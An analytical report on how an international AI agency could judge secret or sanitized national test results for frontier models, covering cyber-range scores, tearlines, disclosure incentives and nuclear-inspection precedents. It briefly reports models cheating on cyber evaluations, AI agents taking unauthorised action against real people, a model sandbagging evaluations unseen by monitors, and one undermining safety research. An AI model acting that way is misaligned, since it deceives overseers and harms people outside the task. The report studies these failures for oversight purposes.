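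The first model to finish was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). An international agency could therefore have read results for a named model within a week of its announcement.

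| Model | Published in 2026 | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, first report | April | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, later report | May | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 |

AISI also reported how far the models got on average, counting both completed and failed attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Because testers later used the same simulation for Kimi K3, readers can compare its average of 17 steps with Opus 4.6's 16.

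Because AISI published the number of attempts, readers can also work out how uncertain the results are. Three successes in ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true success rate. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed three more attempts than the first, but this alone is weak evidence of improvement, because two models that each had a 45% chance of success per attempt would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. AISI had better evidence from a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished until the newer version did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

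According to The Decoder, the testers allowed Mythos Preview 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and its performance was still rising when it reached that limit. An attacker who used more tokens might therefore succeed more often. But the simulated network is much easier to attack than many real ones. The model starts with access to it, no defenders respond, setting off an alarm carries no penalty, and the designers deliberately included a route to the target. Completing the attack shows that a model can carry out a long series of steps against a weak network, but it is much less evidence that the model could attack a well-defended bank.

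Cheating is another reason for caution. In July AISI reported finding it in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The Network's guide gives examples, such as searching for answers online or finding solution files that testers left behind. A count of completed attempts does not show whether a model cheated, so an agency would want the logs. Logs would also help explain why GPT-5.5's result changed from two completions to three, since the testers could have run more attempts or scored an old one differently.

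AISI could be this open because it built the network itself, so the results do not reveal how to break into a real organisation or what an intelligence agency knows about an enemy. It has also published unflattering findings, including an incident in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its own cyber tests.

Its recent biological publications are less useful for comparing models. In October it published studies on whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited information, and on whether removing certain training data makes open protein models safer. Both are relevant to controlling access to dangerous tools, but neither measures how much a particular chatbot would help someone make a weapon.

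### The dispute over British access

In September 2026 AISI lost some of its early access to models. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Later that month Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models.

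The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express noted that he did not list the others, so it is unclear whether they include Mythos 5.1. When Bloomberg asked him how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit. He had good reason to be careful, because Washington had also lifted its June export controls within three weeks, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) had called the US approach to controlling powerful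 models volatile.

The dispute was about access to models, and the reports of the reversal do not mention access to American findings. If AISI receives a model without the American results, it can run its own tests and decide with the developer what to publish, but it will not know how the model scored on the NSA's secret benchmark. If it receives only the American score, it cannot check that score and may be unable to share it.

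An institute with access to models is probably the more useful partner for an international agency, because it can share its findings without American consent. But that access is fragile, because the White House needed only to make a request to two companies, without passing a law or classifying anything. Smaller countries would have even less influence over such a decision than Britain, which has one of the best-funded institutes in the world and is a close American ally.

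### What a country outside these groups could obtain

Indonesia belongs to neither Five Eyes nor the International Network. If it joined an international agency today, its officials could read AISI's reports on Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, as anyone can. Its testers could follow the Network's guide, use AISI's free Inspect testing software and run public tests such as ExploitBench.

They could run these tests on open models without asking a foreign government or company for early access. The results could also give Indonesia a rough idea of what the leading closed models were able to do some months before. In July 2026 AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But Indonesia would get this information too late to affect the closed models' release.

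Indonesia would normally have to test a current closed model using the public version, whose safeguards might hide some of what the model can do. A developer might agree to provide a version without safeguards, but none is required to. The United States could also cut off access, as it did in June.

Indonesia would have no right to the transcripts behind AISI's reports, to anything that Britain and Canada send through Five Eyes, or to the American cyber benchmark. It could ask AISI for unclassified but hazardous material, and the Canadian institute's advice would support sharing it with carefully vetted recipients who had a legitimate need. AISI would still have to decide whether it trusted the Indonesian testers, and the developer might have to agree.

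Joining the agency would not by itself change this, because no national institute has promised to give such a body more than it gives the public. Indonesia would have the least information about biological and nuclear risks. The last joint British and American report on a named model's biological abilities covered o1 and dates from December 2024.

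## How much a sanitized summary proves

American intelligence agencies often need to warn people who aren't allowed to read their secret reports, such as a police chief or a foreign ministry. They can send a tearline, a passage that gives the substance of a secret report without the details that would expose its sources and methods. The name comes from paper reports, which a clerk could tear along a printed line to hand over the releasable part. If the NSA decided to tell an international agency what it had learned about an AI model, the agency would probably receive a similar text and have to judge the model from a few sentences.

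### How officials write a tearline

The rules come from ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a directive that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued in September 2012. In practice the work has four steps:

1. The author marks each portion of the secret report, usually each paragraph, with its own classification level. ODNI's *ICD 710*, the directive on markings, requires authors to use the lowest level that is appropriate.
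2. The author removes sensitive details or replaces them with more general ones. The tearline directive lists eight categories that authors may leave out, including anything that identifies a source and anything that a foreign government supplied on restrictive terms.
3. A reviewer compares the new text with the original, because its facts and judgments must be consistent with the full report. If the reader is foreign, the policy on disclosing intelligence abroad applies as well.
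4. The author marks the new text at its own level, which should be lower than the original's where possible. A tearline can still be secret.

Suppose a secret report contains this sentence: "In ten attempts in March, the model seized control of our copy of a named country's power grid three times, using an unrepaired flaw in a named controller." The tearline might read: "Testing in March found that the model can seize control of networks like those that power companies use." This is true and consistent with the original, and it hides both the flaw and the fact that somebody has mapped a foreign grid. But it also omits the success rate of three in ten, which would have revealed neither.

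The directive does not forbid authors to keep such figures, but it requires consistency, not completeness, and a cautious official could decide that the number of attempts counts as a method. A separate directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, makes analysts describe their sources so that readers can judge the quality and scope of the evidence, but a tearline may leave out that description. The tearline directive makes up for this in one situation. When agencies pass on unchecked reports of threats to particular people or places in the United States, they must label the source "potentially credible" or "undetermined" and tell readers if they later change that judgment. A similar label for AI tests could give the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were on.

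Anyone requesting a tearline may propose the wording, but the originating agency must approve it. That agency generally has seven days to respond, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the United States or its people. It must justify a refusal, which the requester can appeal to the head of the agency. ODNI wrote this procedure for American intelligence agencies, so an international body would need one of them to make the request. The body could still draft the sentence it wanted, including the number of attempts, and ask a friendly office to submit it.

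The directive covers the NSA but not CAISI, which is not an intelligence agency. For a nuclear finding, the Energy Department would also have to confirm that the text contains no Restricted Data.

### One evaluation in six versions

In another invented case, a national institute tests a model on a secret copy of a power company's network. It removes the model's safeguards and allows ten attempts at each of four tasks. It has decided to raise the alarm about any model that completes the whole attack in at least a quarter of its attempts. Officials could release any of six versions of the result.

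| Version | What the agency receives | What it can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | Questions, transcripts, grades, settings and threshold | Check the grading, look for cheating, repeat the test |
| Results by type of task | Finding a flaw, 9 of 10. Exploiting it, 7 of 10. Avoiding alarms, 4 of 10. Whole attack, 3 of 10 | Tell power companies which defences to improve |
| Score with interval | Whole attack in 30% of attempts, 95% interval 7% to 65% | Estimate how often an attack would work and how uncertain that estimate is |
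| Broad band | "Moderate" ability, defined as 20% to 50% | Give a general warning and sort models into rough groups |
| Threshold | "Crossed" | Warn its members, if it trusts the institute's threshold |
| Assessment only | "Cyber risks were assessed before release" | Find out whom to ask |

The agency would need the full record to judge the evidence for itself. It might discover that the model had found a file of answers instead of breaking in. It might also catch a fake, as nuclear inspectors did in 2003 when they determined that documents about uranium from Niger were forged. With any other version, it would have to trust that the testers had graded the attempts correctly.

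Results broken down by type of task are the most useful for a warning. In this case the model set off alarms in six of ten attempts, so a power company with good monitoring would have a reasonable chance of stopping it. Officials would be reluctant to release this breakdown, though, because it helps attackers too.

Results by task, or a score with its interval, would also let the agency compare models that had taken the same test, as readers of AISI's published cyber results can. Bands allow only a much cruder comparison. A model that succeeded in two of ten attempts and one that succeeded in five would both be "moderate". A model that succeeded in six would be in the band above, although the difference between five and six could easily be luck.

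The agency can use a verdict of "crossed" to judge whether a state has broken an agreement only if the agreement fixed both the threshold and the test. The last version fits every possible result, from total failure to ten successes in ten, so it gives the agency no information about the model.

A tearline (a sanitized summary) on an AI test would most likely contain either a broad range for the result or a statement of whether it crossed a threshold, since both give the substance of the finding and reveal little about the method.

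### How "can do it" hides uncertainty

The interval for three successes in ten attempts is wide, 7% to 65%, because there are so few attempts. A model with a true success rate of 15% would succeed at least three times in about 18% of such tests, and a model with a true rate of 50% would succeed three times or fewer in about 17% of them. The result therefore does little to distinguish these two models.

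The difference matters to anyone defending a network. At a success rate of 7%, an attacker would need about 32 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. That many attempts would probably be noticed, and each would cost money. At 65%, three attempts would be enough. A defender who reads only that the model "can do it" cannot tell which situation to prepare for.

A summary of a reassuring result leaves out just as much. If the model had failed all ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from zero to about 31%. A tearline reporting that the model "could not complete the attack" would be accurate, yet the model's true success rate could exceed the institute's threshold, which is 25% in this example.

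The interval measures only chance variation across a small number of attempts. It does not account for weak prompts, an unrealistic network or a model that deliberately does badly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the company pushed its model to evade monitoring, and the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without its monitors noticing. OpenAI says the conditions were artificial and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. Even so, a tester who reported in good faith that a model had failed a task could be wrong because the model underperformed on purpose, and the interval would not reflect that possibility.

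### What developers publish about nuclear tests

A system card is a technical report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing the model's abilities and risks and the tests used to assess them. Government secrecy does not bind developers in most subjects, so their cards show how much testers will publish when they have a choice. The cards usually give the least detail about nuclear risk.

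xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is blunt about it: "We do not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities." The company's reason is that strong international controls against the spread of nuclear weapons already exist. This statement belongs below all six versions, because xAI has no result to sanitize. It is nevertheless more useful than "risks were assessed", since an agency that read it would know not to wait for the company's findings and could ask a government for evidence instead. xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI test its models, so American officials may by now have nuclear results that the company never had.

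Anthropic's account of its work with the NNSA fits the sixth version because it gives no findings. Nuclear risk has also become less prominent in the company's system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, has a section headed "On radiological and nuclear risks". According to the table of contents, it starts on the same page as the sections before and after it, so it can be only a few paragraphs long, while biology takes up about a dozen pages. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, the summary of tests for catastrophic risk lists chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misaligned models, but not nuclear weapons. The table of contents of the September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 has no nuclear heading.

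The heading could be missing for several reasons. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology at about the same time, and the NNSA may have asked for less publicity. The testing could have stopped, or it could have continued without being disclosed. The missing heading does not show whether newer models are safer or more dangerous.

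OpenAI disclosed more about its method in the card for its earlier model o1. Nine specialists in nuclear and radiological subjects questioned a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse. The company had screened them for experience in industry and government, trained them on its four risk levels and given them a 20-question screening exercise. An agency with any of the six versions could use these details, which are not findings, to judge how likely the testers were to miss something.

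### How much more detail biology gets

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, shows how much a nuclear summary could contain if secrecy allowed. Its conclusion is a threshold verdict. Mythos 5.1 "does not cross the CB-2 threshold", which Anthropic defines as replacing the rare experts whom a team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. The card then gives much of the evidence:

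- On two long virology tasks the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable.
- In a test of whether it could design DNA fragments that get past the checks of companies that make DNA, it met every criterion for 1 of 10 viruses. Anthropic's lowest level of concern requires all 10, and the company doubts that the test predicts success in a real laboratory.
- Two chemistry experts thought the model about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0 on a scale of 0 to 4.

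An agency that received only the verdict would not know that the chemistry experts had disagreed so sharply. It might also miss a change in the threshold. In April, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview defined CB-2 as significant help towards weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The company admitted that many models already gave significant help if the phrase was read literally, and it expected to revise the wording. By September, the test was whether a model could replace rare experts. Both models were below CB-2, but the verdicts do not mean quite the same thing, which readers can see because Anthropic publishes its definitions. If the NSA redefined its secret threshold, an agency that received only the word "crossed" could not detect the change.

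A published definition also makes a verdict without scores more useful. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra "meets our Critical threshold" for cyber capability and explained that, with suitable tools and without a person directing each step, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and ways to exploit them. A power company could act on that information without seeing a score.

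Even a long document can mislead through its summary. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results and that Anthropic had reported declines in safety quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. In tests by AISI, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to undermine safety research tasks. Simula's researchers found similar problems in cards from OpenAI and Google, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either on some points. They noticed the declines because the card included the details as well as the headline. A government tearline often contains only the headline, so its readers could not make the same check.

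### How far a one-word verdict should change the agency's mind

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a report supports a claim. It is the probability of receiving the report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of receiving it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the report gives no evidence for or against the claim. "Risks were assessed" has a ratio of 1 if officials would write it whatever the testers found.

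Suppose the agency starts with a 20% belief that a model is dangerous. The national institute's test detects 90% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm about 10% of safe ones. Among 1,000 models like this one, 200 would be dangerous and 800 safe. If the institute reported honestly, the results would be:

- "Crossed" for 180 of the dangerous models and 80 of the safe ones. A model with this verdict has a 69% chance of being dangerous.
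- "Not crossed" for 20 of the dangerous models and 720 of the safe ones. A model with this verdict has about a 3% chance of being dangerous.

A safe model is nine times as likely as a dangerous one to be reported as "not crossed" (90% against 10%), so the report has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of safety. The agency began with odds of 4 to 1 that the model was safe. Multiplying by 9 gives 36 to 1, which is the same 3% risk that the model is dangerous.

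Suppose there is a 30% chance that the government will say "not crossed" whatever the testers found, perhaps because the developer is an important national company. Of the 200 dangerous models, 60 get that verdict regardless of the test. The test misses 14 of the remaining 140, for a total of 74. The same calculation for the safe models gives 744. A model with the verdict "not crossed" therefore has a 74 in 818 chance of being dangerous, or about 9%, and the likelihood ratio has fallen from 9 to 2.5.

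A "crossed" report is still just as strong as evidence. A government that always reassured would never send one, so any that arrives must reflect what the testers found. There are fewer such reports, 126 about dangerous models and 56 about safe ones, but the proportion is unchanged, so the chance that the model is dangerous is still 69%.

If the government is inclined to exaggerate, the effect is reversed. If there is a 30% chance that it will say "crossed" regardless of the result, a "crossed" verdict raises the estimated risk only to 39%, while "not crossed" again lowers it to 3%.

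| The government | Risk after "not crossed" | Risk after "crossed" |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 3% | 69% |
| Has a 30% chance of always reassuring | 9% | 69% |
| Has a 30% chance of always raising the alarm | 3% | 39% |

One government may belong in different rows for different models, because it has reasons to play down the dangers of its own companies' products and play up those of a rival's. The international agency would then have reason to be more skeptical of Washington's evidence when it was alarming about Chinese models or reassuring about American ones. There may also be less obvious motives. An intelligence agency might exaggerate a domestic model's abilities so that it could take control of the model, and a developer might exaggerate them to impress customers. If the international agency were equally skeptical of everything a government sent, it would give too little weight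 to good evidence and too much to poor evidence.

A better test cannot solve this problem. If the institute's test never made a mistake but the 30% suspicion remained, a "not crossed" verdict would still leave a 7% risk, compared with 3% for an honest report from the imperfect test. A government that wanted outsiders to believe its reassurances would therefore gain more by showing that it passes on unwelcome results than by making its secret test more accurate.

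The agency might also blame the wrong people. If a model deliberately underperformed and reduced an honest institute's detection rate from 90% to 60%, a "not crossed" verdict would leave a risk of 10%, almost the same as with the suspect government. The agency could not tell from the verdict alone whether testers had been fooled or officials had lied.

Nobody can measure the 30% chance of automatic reassurance, and member states would certainly disagree about it. An ally that put it at 5% would conclude that the risk was about 4%, while a rival that put it at 80% would conclude that the risk was 17%, barely below its starting estimate. Both would have reasoned correctly from the same one-word report, so a debate about the model could easily turn into a debate about the government that tested it.

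### What silence proves

Officials may also send nothing. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers published in 1981, studied sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it. If ten used cars were rated from 1 to 10 and every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay the price of an average car, one rated 5.5. The sellers of better cars would show their inspection papers, and the average of the remaining cars would drop to 3. The sellers of cars rated 4 and 5 would do better by showing their papers too. This continues until only the seller of the worst car has nothing to gain by speaking, so buyers can take silence as proof of a bad car.

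The argument depends on buyers knowing that every seller has the papers and could show them at no cost. Ronald Dye relaxed this assumption in 1985. In his model, company managers sometimes have no information, and investors cannot tell which managers have some. Managers with bad news can then stay silent and pass for managers who know nothing.

Secrecy similarly lets governments hide bad results. Suppose officials want to publish good results and bury bad ones, with the same test and 20% starting risk as before. If they were always free to publish, their silence would mean that the model had crossed the threshold, and the risk would be 69%. If classification rules blocked half of all results, good and bad alike, silence would imply a risk of about 30%. If the rules blocked nine results in ten, silence would imply a risk of 21%, so the agency would have learned almost nothing.

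Executive Order 14409 comes close to the last case, because it classifies the NSA's benchmarking process whatever the results are. An agency should therefore infer very little from the lack of a published score for an American model. Officials weaken this excuse for not publishing when they make exceptions. They published a report on Kimi K3, which shows that they can release a cyber result when they want to, although that result came from unclassified tests by CAISI and AISI.

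The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* applies Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning, without naming them, to a real refusal to disclose. The advocacy group requested a copy of a study of plutonium cores by JASON, a panel of scientists who advise the US government. The NNSA redacted all of it even though it was marked unclassified. The group argued that if the study had supported the NNSA's plans to make new cores, the NNSA would have had an interest in releasing it. The argument has some force because the marking rules out classification, the usual innocent explanation, but it isn't proof, since the government also protects some unclassified information. The argument is much weaker for a classified AI evaluation, because officials would have had to withhold a favourable result too.

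If a government agreed before testing to report every verdict within, say, 30 days, a missing verdict would look suspicious. Officials would probably insist on an exception for national security, and the more often they used it, the less an agency could infer from a missing verdict.

### Whether trust can recover over time

A state that gave a false assurance would risk losing credibility on every later model, and an institute such as AISI depends on other countries taking its work seriously. This is a good reason to put the chance of deception for some institutes well below 30%. But reputation deters lying only if others can discover the lie, and they seldom can when the test is secret. Joel Sobel also showed in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) that an informant with hostile interests may tell the truth for a long time in order to be believed when the stakes are high. A government could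 report accurately on ten ordinary models and lie about the one that gave it a military advantage. Writing about the domestic use of AI, the Federation of American Scientists warns against relying entirely on "institutional faith", and foreign governments have even less reason to rely on it than Americans do.

Repeated reports add little if officials might have decided at the start to give reassuring answers, because later verdicts would then come from the same decision as the first. Three honest "not crossed" verdicts from independent tests of the same model would reduce the risk from 20% to about 0.03%. But with the 30% suspicion, one verdict leaves a risk of 9%, and three leave it at about 8.5%.

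Reports on many models are more informative, because an honest institute should sometimes find a problem. If each model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, the test in the example would give a "crossed" verdict about 26% of the time. An honest government would then report ten reassuring verdicts in a row only about 5% of the time, while one that always reassured would do so every time. After such a run, the agency's suspicion should rise from 30% to about 90%. That figure depends on how common dangerous models are, and a country whose developers lag behind could truthfully report a long run of harmless ones.

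A "crossed" verdict on a model from one of the government's own national champions would be far better for the government's credibility than a reassuring one, since a government that always reassured would never issue it. The agency should still check which model received the verdict. Officials would have little to lose by admitting that an old model was dangerous once its successor had replaced it, and a harsh report on a foreign competitor would not show how they treat their own companies.

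Later incidents are the strongest of the three replies. A model with a "not crossed" verdict might turn out to be dangerous because the testers made an honest mistake. But honest testers in the example miss only 10% of dangerous models, whereas a government that always reassures gives every one of them a clean verdict. One such case should therefore raise the agency's estimate of the probability that the government always reassures from 30% to about 81%. Officials could still claim that the model had been below their secret threshold, or that a jailbreak or an added tool had changed what it could do. The agency could not easily refute these claims without the original record.

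The absence of incidents gives much less reassurance. If a dangerous model had a 5% chance of causing a visible incident each year, one quiet year would lower the 9% risk to 8.6%. Ten quiet years would lower it to under 6%, but by then few people would still be using the model. The wait could be even longer for nuclear weapons, because a model might give expert help with a bomb design for years without an incident if nobody who asked had the plutonium or enriched uranium to build it.

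## How nuclear and chemical inspectors used secret national evidence

Since 1991, nuclear and chemical inspectors have used secret evidence supplied by governments to check government reports they doubted. Sometimes they use the evidence as a pointer to decide where to look, and base their conclusion on what they find there. They also use it as proof that directly supports the conclusion, in which case anyone who accepts the conclusion must also trust the government that supplied the evidence. Inspectors mostly got into difficulty when they could not visit a site and had only the secret evidence.

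### North Korea's buried waste

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In 1992 North Korea gave it a list of the country's nuclear material. A plant that separates plutonium from used reactor fuel also produces liquid waste, and the composition of the plutonium should match that of the waste. In North Korea's samples it did not, which suggested that the country had undeclared plutonium, as Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* explains. Mistakes in such declarations are common. The IAEA said it had resolved some minor ones with the North Koreans, but the major ones remained unexplained after months of questions.

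American satellites had photographed two places where North Korea seemed to be storing nuclear waste. Samples from these sites might have shown how much plutonium the plant had really produced. On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, requested access to both, according to the IAEA's account. He used the clause on special inspections, which applies when routine visits and the state's own explanations are not enough, but North Korea refused.

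Blix needed the support of the IAEA's 35-nation Board of Governors, which saw the American photographs at a closed meeting. A former IAEA official told PNNL, an American national laboratory, that the photographs showed a waste area that North Korea had later covered with earth, grass and trees. The official recalled that the photographs were enough to win the Board's support, and said that such presentations have since become more common.

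The Board twice called on North Korea to cooperate. The Independent reported that Ri Tcheul, a North Korean envoy, had warned that his country might tear up its agreement if inspectors insisted on visiting sites it considered secret. North Korea also objected that the IAEA was acting on intelligence from an enemy. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found it in breach of its agreement and said that the IAEA could not rule out the diversion of nuclear material (IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency*). A 1994 deal with the United States postponed the question, and inspectors never sampled the waste.

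The photographs persuaded the Board, but its members did not have to take the Americans' word about the plutonium, because the IAEA had found the mismatch in its own samples. Regardless of what was under the trees, North Korea's refusal also breached an agreement it had signed.

### The UN Special Commission in Iraq

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) after the 1991 Gulf War to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Governments lent experts to UNSCOM and passed on tips, and American U-2 spy planes flew missions for it. In June 1991, inspectors acting on American intelligence photographed a convoy carrying uranium enrichment equipment out of a base near Fallujah while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Later, a member state's tip about imports led UNSCOM to suppliers' records,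 which showed that Iraq had bought tens of tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. In July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological warfare agents.

In 1996 and 1997, UNSCOM inspectors also eavesdropped on Saddam Hussein's innermost security forces, carrying commercial receivers that picked up their coded radio traffic. The recordings were hand-carried to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States, according to Lippman and Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*. UNSCOM had good reason to listen, since it believed these forces were hiding weapons from its inspectors, but the conversations could also help anyone who wanted to overthrow Saddam. In January 1999, Gellman (1999) reported that, according to people close to UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, Annan had convincing evidence that the inspectors had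 helped collect intelligence for American efforts to undermine the regime.

UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, denied it: "Are we spies? Absolutely not!" (RFE/RL, *Iraq*, 1999). *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that American officials admitted receiving intelligence through the inspectors but called it a by-product of the search for weapons. According to *Time*, some of these officials believed that Annan's staff had leaked the story to get rid of Butler, who was more confrontational than Annan.

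On 2 March Gellman reported a separate operation that UNSCOM had known nothing about. American technicians who installed and ran the inspectors' monitoring equipment had hidden antennas in it to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* points out that this operation had nothing to do with UNSCOM's task of finding banned weapons. A White House spokesman replied that everything the United States did was meant to help UNSCOM break through Iraqi concealment, but refused to discuss whether UNSCOM had known (CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*).

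Iraq had long called the inspectors spies, and the reports gave it evidence. The Arms Control Association wrote in early 1999 that they might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. UNSCOM's inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and they never returned. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), whose staff were UN employees instead of experts on loan from governments. Blix, who led UNMOVIC, insisted that intelligence should flow only from governments to inspectors.

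### Tips and forgeries before the 2003 war

In November 2002 the Security Council sent inspectors back to Iraq and asked all UN members to give them information about banned weapons, including sites to visit and people to interview. Blix later said UNMOVIC found something at only three of the sites intelligence agencies suggested, and no weapons of mass destruction at any of them. In January 2003 a search of an Iraqi scientist's home turned up some 2,000 pages of nuclear documents. The IAEA analysed all of them (UN News' *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity*) and found nothing that changed its view of Iraq's programme.

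These visits were useful even when inspectors found nothing, because they tested the intelligence. Governments sometimes relied on intelligence without testing it. On 5 February US Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the Security Council satellite photographs of an Iraqi munitions depot and said the trucks in them were there to decontaminate chemical weapons. Blix replied nine days later that two of the pictures had been taken weeks apart and that the movements could just as easily have been routine. His inspectors knew the depot, and a photograph alone could not show what the trucks were for.

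The IAEA could do more with documents about uranium from Niger because it received the text. The American and British governments had claimed that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, and the IAEA asked to see the evidence. In February 2003 the Americans supplied documents about a plan by Niger to send Iraq several tons of uranium. A foreign government had given them the documents, and according to the declassified CIA note *Iraq* (2003), the Americans told the IAEA that they had concerns about whether the documents were genuine.

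IAEA staff compared the documents' format, contents and signatures with those of letters they had from Niger's government (Voice of America). They also asked Iraq and Niger about the alleged deal. One letter bore a "childlike" signature that was clearly not the president's. Another was dated October 2000 but carried the signature of a man who had not been foreign minister for 14 years, according to CNN (2003). On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix as the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake* (Warrick, 2003) reported that independent experts agreed. Four days after ElBaradei's statement, the CIA accepted the finding in a note.

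A sanitized summary would have hidden the forgery. If the IAEA had received only the sentence "Niger agreed to sell Iraq uranium", it could not have compared signatures or checked dates. ElBaradei said that "a number of states" had provided the documents, so the IAEA might also have counted the same forgery more than once.

Britain stood by its own claim. Ministers said it rested on other intelligence, which came from a foreign service and which they were not free to share. A British inquiry led by Lord Butler saw that intelligence and concluded in 2004 that the claim was well founded. The IAEA could not check the intelligence, so outsiders must either trust the inquiry or suspend judgment.

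The IAEA exposed the forgery in only about a month, but this did not prevent the war. Nine days after ElBaradei's speech and three days before the invasion, Vice President Dick Cheney still claimed that Iraq had "reconstituted nuclear weapons" (Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*).

### The documents Iran could not copy

In 2005 a member state told the IAEA about a collection of documents on nuclear weapons work in Iran. The material, later known as the "alleged studies", included videos and over a thousand pages of letters, reports, engineering drawings and slides. It described three projects: converting uranium into a compound called green salt, testing high explosives, and redesigning the nose of the Shahab 3 missile to hold a new payload.

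From February to May 2008 the IAEA showed Iran some of the material on screen and asked for an explanation. Iran replied in a 117-page presentation, accepting that some names, places and organisations were correct but calling the documents forged, mainly because of faults in their form and format. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2008), ElBaradei reported that Iran had complained it could not prove the documents were forged without copies, and he regretted that he could not provide any.

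ElBaradei (2008) explained in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board* that the IAEA had received much of the material only in electronic form, and that the governments that supplied it had not authorised copies for Iran. He thought that releasing the documents that would not help anyone build a weapon would "clearly help" his investigators. These included papers that supposedly connected the three projects, which mattered because a uranium project or a missile project is much less alarming on its own. In another *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*, he publicly called on the governments concerned to let him share the material.

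One of the disputed papers was a 2003 letter from an engineering company with handwritten notes about the missile project. An unnamed American source told Common Dreams (2008), a news site sceptical of the accusations, that the United States had refused to give Iran a copy because Iranian security staff might identify the writer by the handwriting. This was a serious concern, since the writer could have been executed, but the refusal also meant that Iran could not examine the notes, which were the suspicious part. Iran said that the original letter had no notes, according to Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009). Iran's ambassador to the IAEA argued that the United States had handed over no originals because it had none (International Business Times' *Iran dismisses bomb studies intelligence as forged*).

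Not having copies of the secret documents made it harder for Iran to defend itself, but it could still have answered more than it did. The IAEA asked Iran to say which parts of the documents were true and which were false, to produce the originals of letters it admitted existed, and to let inspectors interview people and visit three workshops. Iran didn't need copies to do any of this, and the IAEA offered to discuss ways of protecting Iran's conventional military secrets. Iran had not agreed to these requests by September 2008, and the lack of copies gave it an excuse for not offering a defence.

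### How the IAEA judged the documents

By November 2011 the IAEA (2011) was willing to call its information about Iran's weapons work "overall, credible". It explained how it had reached this judgment without describing its most sensitive sources:

- Staff looked at whether the technical details, names and dates fitted together across the documents.
- They questioned the member state that had supplied the collection about its sources and about the forensic tests it had run.
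- They compared the collection with procurement, travel and financial records from more than ten member states.
- They added satellite images, published papers and interviews, including one with a leading member of the smuggling network that had supplied Iran.

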